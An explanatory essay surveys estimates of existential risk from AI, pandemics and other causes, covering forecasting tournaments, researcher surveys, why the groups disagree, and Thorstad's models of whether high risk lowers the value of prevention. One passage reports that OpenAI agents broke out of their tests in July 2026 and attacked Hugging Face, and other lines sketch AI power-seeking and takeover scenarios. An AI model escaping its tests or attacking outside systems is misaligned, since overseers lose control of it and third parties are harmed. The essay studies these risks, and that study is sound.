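Only natural risks have a long record. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers had a 1 in 300 chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been (299/300)^3000, or about 1 in 22,000. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have been 74%. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, a guide from a careers charity, cites Toby Ord's estimate that all natural risks together are very unlikely to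 exceed 1 in 300 per century. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put them at 1 in 10,000. The record is flawed because only a species that has survived can look back at it, but astronomers and geologists can also count craters and eruptions. Anyone who puts the total risk above 1% per century must therefore think that nearly all of it comes from human activity.

Ord thinks the probability of existential catastrophe is high, at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. He gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, while nuclear war and climate change got 1 in 1,000 each. He described these figures as very rough. They are also one careful researcher's estimates from more than six years ago, before ChatGPT and the recent progress in AI. MacAskill, who has worked closely with Ord, put the risk of extinction this century at about 1%.

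The most thorough attempt to collect such forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, recruited 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made their own forecasts and then debated them in groups, typically spending dozens of hours on the task. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives the totals for all causes in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Longterm Wiki reproduces the institute's medians for extinction caused by AI.

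Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes this round. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after they removed people invited by mistake. Half of those who answered the questions about extinction gave a probability of at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%.

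The newest figures from a standing panel come from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the probability of disasters that kill more than 10% of the world's population, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports medians of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 among AI experts, and 0.1% and 0.88% among superforecasters, with higher figures for the whole century.

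Individuals have also estimated the risk from AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, gave his estimate in September 2026 after a colleague resigned in protest. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow development.

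| Who made the estimate | When | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 100 years | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
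| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Same | No limit | 10% (median), 18% (mean) |
| AI experts on the standing panel | Mid-2026 | AI disaster killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | Mid-2026 | Same | By 2100 | 2.4% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction from AI | 10 years | Over 10% |

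The rows describe different events. AI Impacts includes a future in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control of its affairs, so its 10% isn't a 10% chance of extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be worse than any war in history, but it would leave more than 7 billion people alive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" harm within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Its threshold for "catastrophic" is even lower: more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A single severe hurricane can cost that much.

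The estimates also cover different periods. If the risk stayed constant, Hubinger's 10% per decade would come to about 55% by 2100, since 0.9^7.5 is about 0.45. He probably doesn't mean that, because he may think the danger will pass once people learn to control such systems. Even so, his figure can't be cited as agreeing with a forecast for the whole century.

### How people arrive at these numbers

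Human extinction has never happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability by counting past cases. One substitute is to break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. 80,000 Hours did this with an early survey of AI researchers. It multiplied a 75% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within a century by a 5% chance that the result would be extremely bad, to get about 4%.

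Multiplying the probabilities of each step magnifies small disagreements. Nanda's argument requires, roughly, that within his lifetime someone builds AI more capable than people, that this AI has reason to seek power, that nobody stops it, and that everyone dies as a result. Someone who thinks each of these steps is 60% likely, given the ones before it, gets 0.6^4, or 13%. Someone who thinks each is 30% likely gets 0.8%, which is 16 times lower, even though the two differ by only a factor of two on each step. The product can also be too low, because people often forget other routes to the same outcome.

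Surveys and tournaments replace the calculation with a judgement. Forecasting contests normally reward accurate predictions, but no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers of the 2022 tournament tested a substitute, paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to think hard and understand opposing views. But a participant who knows what the others believe can win the bonus even if all of them are wrong.

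Estimates of very small probabilities can also be unreliable. In a survey of Americans by the researcher Spencer Greenberg, over 30% put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 in 10 million. Astronomers put the chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth at about 1 in 5,000 per century. Even if only 1 in 100 such impacts killed everyone, the risk from asteroids alone would exceed these respondents' figure for all causes combined. They probably meant "it won't happen" and chose a number that looked small enough. Karger himself warns that we don't know how to elicit forecasts of such small probabilities.

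### Why the groups disagree

In 2022 the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters'. The gap is larger when researchers pick participants for their opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who already disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a factor of about 170. They worked together to find the questions that divided them, but neither group changed its estimate much.

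Different expectations about how fast AI would advance once explained part of this. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI when they had to assume that AI would match human abilities by 2070. The same increase would raise their median estimate from 0.38% to at least 1.5%.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress now explain much less of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups on the 2026 panel give an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. The institute's demanding definition of AGI includes doing better work than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and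 the median superforecaster in 2047. Yet the superforecasters' probability of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is still half the experts'. When they had to assume rapid progress, both groups roughly doubled their estimates, so the ratio stayed about the same. The two groups disagree about how dangerous such systems will be once they exist and how well people will respond.

The gap for this kind of disaster has narrowed since 2022, when the tournament's experts gave it a 12% chance and its superforecasters 2.13%. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from a lower expert estimate. But the 2026 panel contains different people, and the tournament drew on specialists in existential risk, so the change doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

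Selection also affects expert estimates, because people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to study the question. A group of specialists will therefore include many who were worried before they started, and 80,000 Hours expects estimates from the field to be too high for this reason. The effect is probably strongest in the interviews behind some of the alarming figures of September 2026. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies, including Nanda and Irving. According to a Czech report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the interviewers approached people through their own contacts, those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say, and the organisers acknowledge that the sample isn't representative.

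Bias could also make the estimates too low. AI researchers earn their living from the technology and may prefer not to think of it as lethal. Employees of the leading companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because it found its invitees through conferences where those companies now publish less. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could only compare known characteristics, which didn't include how worried the non-respondents were.

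### How well forecasters have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with what happened. The largest errors were about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
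| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An earlier experiment found the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have also had to revise their expectations. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

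The rest of the tournament's results don't support trusting the experts about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts seem to expect fast change in whatever field they study, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

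The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so nobody can yet use the results to decide between 3% and 0.38%.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first AI Impacts survey, cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It suggests that AI forecasts might do better because progress in many technologies has been remarkably regular. That regularity helps in forecasting test scores, but extinction has no trend to extend, and a rule that assumes no change would have correctly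 predicted survival in every century so far, whatever the real danger was.

The errors about AI bear on one step of the argument. If systems are improving faster than superforecasters expected, dangerous systems may arrive sooner, and anyone whose low estimate of the risk rested on slow progress should raise it. The other steps are whether AI systems would turn on people, whether anyone could stop them and whether everyone would die. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence about any of these, and no forecaster has a record on them. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters put at 1% and the experts at 9%.

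### The case against relying on the numbers

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction aren't falsifiable, as scientific claims must be. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* adds that the people who make these predictions say very little about how extinction would happen.

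A short calculation supports her. Suppose an observer finds two estimates of the chance of extinction in the next ten years, 10% and 0.1%, equally credible. The high estimate implies a 90% chance of survival and the low one 99.9%, so if humanity survives the decade, the observer's confidence in the high estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%. Waiting ten years would therefore do little to settle the disagreement, and if extinction occurred, nobody would be left to learn from it. Forecasters can look for earlier signs, as the participants in the adversarial collaboration did, but they first have to agree on what those signs would mean.

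The answers also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The two events sound almost the same, but the median answers in December 2024 were 2042 and 2098. If wording can move a date by 56 years, the 10% for extinction or disempowerment could also partly reflect how the organisers worded the question. AI Impacts offers a partial defence in its *FAQ*. It used four versions of that question in 2023, and the medians were 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. However, those versions resemble each other more than the two questions about automation do.

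People can also repeat a familiar number without thinking it through. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. He warns that their answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo published polls. People read those polls too, so when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says that 10% "doesn't seem unreasonable", as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports, it is hard to tell how much new evidence his estimate adds.

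Some sceptics go further and argue that the real probability is low. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a deadly virus from a computer's design to building with Lego without instructions, because a single error in the sequence, temperature or order of assembly ruins the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who is more worried, answers that a clever enough system could trick people into doing the laboratory work, since many researchers already ask AI which experiments to run. Xing's point is a reason to think extinction within a few years is less likely, but it is less reassuring about the rest of the century, because AI systems and their human helpers could acquire the practical skills needed.

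Khlaaf's objection, unlike Xing's, gives no reason to think the risk is small. If the estimates are worthless, then 0.01% is as unfounded as 10%, and a government that ignores the problem is in effect relying on a very low figure. One response to not knowing whom to trust is to average. Someone who gives 95% weight to the sceptical group in the adversarial collaboration and 5% to the concerned group gets

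0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%

which is above Nanda's threshold. The high estimate supplies almost all of that total. This makes averaging easy to abuse, since anyone can pull the result up by naming a large enough number, and the 5% needs some justification of its own. The concerned group can point to AI's unexpectedly fast progress and to agents that break out of their tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they attacked the company Hugging Face. Those are good reasons to give the group some weight, though they don't tell us whether it should be 5% or 1%. At 1%, the average falls to about 0.3%.

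### What follows if only the low estimates are right

A reader who sides with the superforecasters of 2022 should reject both of Nanda's claims. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, well below Nanda's 1%, and the chance of extinction from biological causes at about 0.01%, a tenth of his 0.1% threshold. The periods roughly match, since someone in their twenties in 2022 would be near the end of a long life in 2100.

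Nanda accepts that if the low estimates are right, the moral claims he sets aside, such as strong longtermism, may matter much more. He also writes that people who disagree with him about the probabilities should disagree with most of how the effective altruism movement spends its resources. A reader who holds a person-affecting view and believes the low estimates can't use his argument to conclude that AI and pandemics are worth devoting a career to.

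They can't conclude that the risks are negligible either, since 0.38% of 8 billion people is about 30 million expected deaths. Nanda also never showed that a risk has to reach 1% to be worth reducing. Whether preventing these deaths should be a priority depends on how many of them a given sum of money or career could prevent.

Extinction is also the wrong outcome for this reader to focus on. If only present people count, a disaster that kills half of them is half as bad as one that kills them all, and Nanda says the distinction between extinction and the collapse of civilisation doesn't matter much to him. The same superforecasters put the chance of some catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 9%. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to at least 72 million expected deaths, more than twice the expected deaths from AI extinction. The forecasters also considered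 nuclear weapons a more likely cause of such a catastrophe than AI, at 4% against 2.13%. MacAskill, who disagrees with this reader about future generations, thinks a sane world would do far more about such catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. Someone who trusts the low estimates can agree with him, and would have more reason than Nanda to work on nuclear war first.

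## Whether high risk lowers the value of preventing extinction

A higher risk of extinction strengthens the probability argument, but David Thorstad holds that it usually weakens the stakes argument. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably succumb to another catastrophe before long even if it survives this century, so preventing the first one adds only a short period of history. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about a 1 in 9 chance of surviving ten centuries and a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving a hundred.

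Thorstad first made this case in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed it in *High risk, low reward* (2023). For the sake of argument, he accepts the total view and judges actions by their expected value, so people who hold the stakes argument can't reject his conclusion by disputing his ethical assumptions.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. The model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards.

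Humanity gets the value of this century if it survives the century, which has a probability of 1 − r. It gets the value of the next one if it survives both, with a probability of (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + …]

Multiplying V by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. So V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r), and

V = v(1 − r)/r

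At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

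The value of reducing extinction risk by a given proportion does not depend on the starting risk. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because it is ten times as likely to save humanity but gives humanity a tenth as much future.

The gain also can't be more than v. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one extra century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than Bostrom's figures. If a century contains 10 billion lives, reducing the risk by a trillionth of its current level saves a hundredth of a life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than that.

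High risk weakens the argument more when the reduction is absolute. If f is a fixed amount taken off the risk, the gain is fv/r, so it is a hundredth as large when the risk is a hundred times higher. The table applies Thorstad's formula to the earlier example of a programme that cuts this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points, assuming 10 billion lives per century. The figures in lives were calculated for this report and don't appear in his paper.

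| Risk per century | Gain | Present lives saved (at most) | All lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.005v | 8 million | 50 million |
| 2% | 0.05v | 8 million | 500 million |
| 0.2% | 0.5v | 8 million | 5 billion |

Counting future lives makes the programme about six times as valuable if there is a constant risk of 20%, compared with more than a million times as valuable if the future is fixed at 10^16 people.

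### If later centuries are worth more

A constant v is unrealistic, since later centuries may contain more people with longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore lets value grow. Under linear growth, the Nth century is worth N times as much as the first, and a relative reduction of f is worth fv/r. Under quadratic growth it is worth N^2 times as much, and the reduction is worth fv(2 − r)/r^2. He also considers cubic growth, which might occur if settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. These are his figures for a 10% relative reduction this century:

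| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises the value of reducing risk most when the risk is low, because the most valuable centuries come late and humanity is unlikely to reach them if the risk stays high. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% should value the reduction about 11,000 times as much as someone who puts it at 20%.

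Value may grow faster in the near term than it does in these models. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that value could rise quickly to a ceiling set by the available energy, and that a century at this ceiling could be worth more than a billion times as much as ours. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered growth of this kind.

The timing of growth makes a large difference. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and value jumps to a billion times its present level after twenty centuries. By the same reasoning as before, a 10% relative reduction is worth 0.1 × 0.8^20 × 1 billion v, or about 1.2 million v. If the jump takes a hundred centuries, the gain falls to about 0.1v. The stakes argument can therefore hold even if the risk stays high permanently, provided humanity becomes vastly larger within the next couple of thousand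 years. Thorstad's doubts about cubic growth apply here too. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and settlers would have to be intent on expansion for many centuries.

If value grew exponentially forever, the sum could be infinite. At a risk of 20% per century, growth of 25% per century would be enough. Thorstad rejects such growth as implausible, noting that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

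He also considers a programme that reduces the risk in every future century, not just this one. If every century has the same value v and the same risk r, cutting the risk by a fraction f is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% reduction is worth five-ninths of v. A permanent 90% reduction is worth 45v. It isn't worth more because the remaining 2% risk per century would still end humanity after about fifty centuries on average.

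Thorstad still allows that some projects to prevent extinction may be justified by their benefits to people alive today. He told Vanderbilt University, where he teaches, that his paper supports "balanced and moderate approaches to existential risk".

### A short period of danger

Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan named this dangerous period the time of perils. He imagined civilisations on many planets discovering how to destroy themselves. Some learn what they must not do and become safe, and the others perish. Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis the most plausible way to hold both that present risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable.

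Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to q. A relative reduction of f this century still raises the chance of surviving it by fr, but survival now leads to two things:

- The dangerous centuries, including this one, are worth v[1 + (1 − r) + … + (1 − r)^(N−1)], which equals v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r.
- The safe period is worth v(1 − q)/q by the Simple Model, and humanity reaches it only by surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, with a probability of (1 − r)^(N−1).

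Multiplying both by fr gives

gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is at most v, so a large gain must come from the second. If q is 0.01%, the safe period is worth 9,999v. The table shows the gain from a 10% relative reduction. Thorstad gives the figures for 20% from two centuries onwards, and the others are new calculations using his formula.

| Length of the danger, in centuries | r = 2% | r = 20% |
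|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 19.6v | 160v |
| 5 | 18.5v | 82v |
| 10 | 16.7v | 26.9v |
| 20 | 13.7v | 3.0v |
| 50 | 7.5v | 0.1v |

High risk strengthens the stakes argument only if the danger is brief. If the danger lasts one century, raising the risk from 2% to 20% makes the reduction ten times as valuable. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same increase makes the reduction less than a quarter as valuable. The reduction is equally valuable at both risk levels if the danger lasts between 12 and 13 centuries.

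One commenter on the forum version worked out how brief the period of danger must be. The second term contains r(1 − r)^(N−1), which rises with r only while N is less than 1/r. At Ord's estimate of one in six, a further increase in risk makes prevention more valuable only if the danger will last less than 600 years.

The table also assumes that the programme removes the same fraction of a large risk as of a small one. If it instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, higher risk never makes the programme more valuable. With one dangerous century, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 100v whether the risk is 2% or 20%. With twenty such centuries, it is worth about 68v at a risk of 2% and 1.5v at 20%. So when the danger is brief, high risk strengthens the stakes argument only to the extent that a large risk is easier to cut by a given number of points.

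The level of risk after the dangerous period matters as much as the length of that period. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries, the gain Thorstad calculates is 160v if the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, 16v if it falls to 0.1%, and 1.6v if it falls to 1%.

Thorstad illustrates the difference with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the days they have.

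### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

People who think the risk is high usually blame technology that has become powerful enough to destroy us. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning might suggest that the risk will rise. Anyone who relies on the time of perils hypothesis has to explain why the risk will instead fall by a large factor, such as the 2,000-fold reduction from 20% to 0.01%.

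#### Space settlement

If people lived on several planets, humanity could survive the loss of one. Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space for this reason, and Elon Musk has given the same reason for settling Mars.

Thorstad agrees that space settlement would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a superintelligent machine in control of Earth, and he suspects that people able to infect everyone on Earth could also get their virus to another planet. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, since nothing travels faster than light and they would have years of warning. But they are many millennia away, and the danger has to end sooner than that for preventing extinction to keep its high value.

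Commenters on the forum version think Thorstad underrates nearby colonies. Mars settlements would have sealed living quarters and closely monitored air, which would make a pandemic easier to stop. If the number of colonies doubled every century, there would be about a million after twenty centuries, and they could be on asteroids or in artificial habitats instead of planets. Thorstad thinks this pace is too fast, at least if it requires reaching other stars. Another commenter points out that sending weapons across space may be easier than building trust across it, so settlement could add to the danger. Space settlement gives better protection against accidents than against an enemy who means to reach every colony.

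#### Wiser institutions

Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength has grown faster than its judgement, and hopes it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so sharply.

He tests the idea by imagining a united world. A country with a twentieth of the world's population might consider only the harm to its own citizens when it decides how much to spend on prevention. A united world would consider the harm to everyone, but this makes the harm it counts at most twenty times as large, far short of the 2,000-fold reduction needed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people needn't reduce a risk in proportion to how much they care about it. A twentyfold increase in concern might achieve very little, or it might secure a treaty that removes most of the danger.

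Thorstad looks at proposals to make governments more patient, such as citizens' assemblies and commissioners who speak for future generations. He thinks these would help, but that voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

#### Growing wealth

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason in a 2020 paper. Economists have suggested that pollution rises as a country industrialises and then falls as it grows rich, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner applies the idea to existential risk. In his model the risk at any time is

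risk = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of work on safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, additional consumption does less for them and they have more to lose by dying. They therefore move workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

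Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several doubts. In the model, the risk comes from consumption, whereas most people who estimate a high risk attribute it to technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also be used to steer one towards us, and Ord himself advises against developing one. Finally, Aschenbrenner assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but each country would rather leave prevention to others. People who think the risk is high usually complain that the world spends far too little on prevention, which makes this last doubt hard for them to answer.

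#### Advanced AI

An AI system that shared human aims might protect us from every other threat. Bostrom suggests that such a system could put civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage existential risks. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. In the forum version he says that if the other arguments fail, finding out whether this one is right becomes even more important.

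His objection leaves AI aside, which limits what it proves, since many people who think the risk is high think so because of AI. They expect very capable systems within decades, and one commenter reasons that any AI able to wipe out people on several planets could also protect them if it shared our aims. For someone with these beliefs, the prospect of very capable AI is a reason to think both that the risk is high and that the danger will be brief.

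AI would still have to remove other risks besides its own. Ord attributes about 8.6 percentage points of this century's risk to other human causes. If that risk remained in every later century, the future would be worth only about 11v. An AI system would also have to keep protecting us for millions of years, which another commenter doubts. And if one power controlled the world permanently and ruled badly, that could itself be an existential catastrophe.

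### Other corrections to the sums

Thorstad extended his criticism in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He begins with Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The risk in question is the total over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average less than about 2 in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for the present. A tiny reduction in the total risk therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk in nearly every century.

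People alive today can't control most of those centuries. Each generation would have to make sacrifices for later ones and could not make its successors do the same. If the goal were an average risk of 1 in a million per century, and this century's risk were 1 in 10, then 100,000 later generations would have to reduce their risk to zero to make up for it.

The paper also criticises calculations that consider one danger and ignore the rest. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what it would cost to save a year of life by spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 10 billion people. Thorstad redoes the sums with a total existential risk of 20% per century:

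| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk, and a benefit only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

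The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Almost all the original estimates are lower than that. With a total risk of 20%, only the most favourable estimates are below $100, and none are if the spending reduces the risk only in this century.

These costs depend heavily on the level of background risk. If the total risk is 1% per century and the reduction in risk lasts, the costs in the lower two rows are almost the same as the original ones. People who work on pandemics therefore have a particular reason to hope that others reduce the risk from AI, because protecting the world from disease is worth much less if something else soon destroys it.

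Thorstad's remaining correction is for the expected decline in population. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Extinction would then mean the loss of at most 38 billion lives, including those of the 8 billion people alive now. That is less than five times the loss already included in the probability argument.

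This would remove most of the difference between the two arguments, but only if birth rates stayed low for many centuries. They might rise if groups with large families came to make up more of the population, or if technology made it easier to raise children. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and fertility treatment haven't stopped the decline. He concedes that digital minds could be different, since someone could program them to multiply. If only 30 billion people are still to come, persuading people to have more children could also do more good than reducing the risk of extinction.

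A reader objects in *There's a typo in the title of this post* that none of these is a mistake in moral mathematics. This is a fair criticism of Thorstad's title, because he disputes assumptions about future risk and population but accepts the rule for adding up lives. Better evidence about the future could therefore overturn his corrections as well as the assumptions he criticises.

### Uncertainty about future risk

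The most important reply from defenders of the stakes argument relies on the fact that nobody knows how dangerous later centuries will be. They need to show only a reasonable chance that the risk will fall, because the scenarios in which it does contain nearly all the value.

Suppose someone gives 90% credence to a constant risk of 20% and 10% credence to one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.01%. A 10% relative reduction is worth 0.1v in the first case and 200v in the second, so its expected value is

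0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 200v = 20.1v

which is about 200 times what the Simple Model gives. The safe scenario supplies more than 99% of it. With only 1% credence in that scenario, the reduction is still worth about 2v. The constant-risk scenario contributes more only if the credence falls below about 1 in 2,000. (These sums are also new arithmetic with Thorstad's formulas.)

A commenter on the forum version puts the chance of lasting safety above 50%, citing cheap ways to detect and sterilise germs, local production that could restart after a disaster, and AI that enforces bans on dangerous weapons for billions of years. He compares the point to the economist Martin Weitzman's result that, if we don't know which discount rate is correct, the lowest plausible one determines how much the distant future counts. This is because the higher rates soon reduce the value of the future to almost nothing,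 so they add little to the average.

Matthew Rendall makes a similar argument in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). He distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers of transition. Superintelligent AI may kill us when it first appears, but if it doesn't, we may not have to face the same risk again. Superintelligence may also turn out to be impossible, in which case the danger never existed. Treating it as a risk that humanity faces anew every century exaggerates the chance of eventual extinction.

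Rendall's example of a constant rate is the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change. It assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year, which implies less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds that far too low and thinks we could reasonably give a 5–10% chance to some development that secures our long-term survival. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, he called the figure "just my subjective judgement".

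In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes the same reply to the later paper, arguing that Thorstad's corrections remove a few zeros from a number that has dozens, and that even a low probability of reaching lasting safety leaves the expected value of prevention extremely large.

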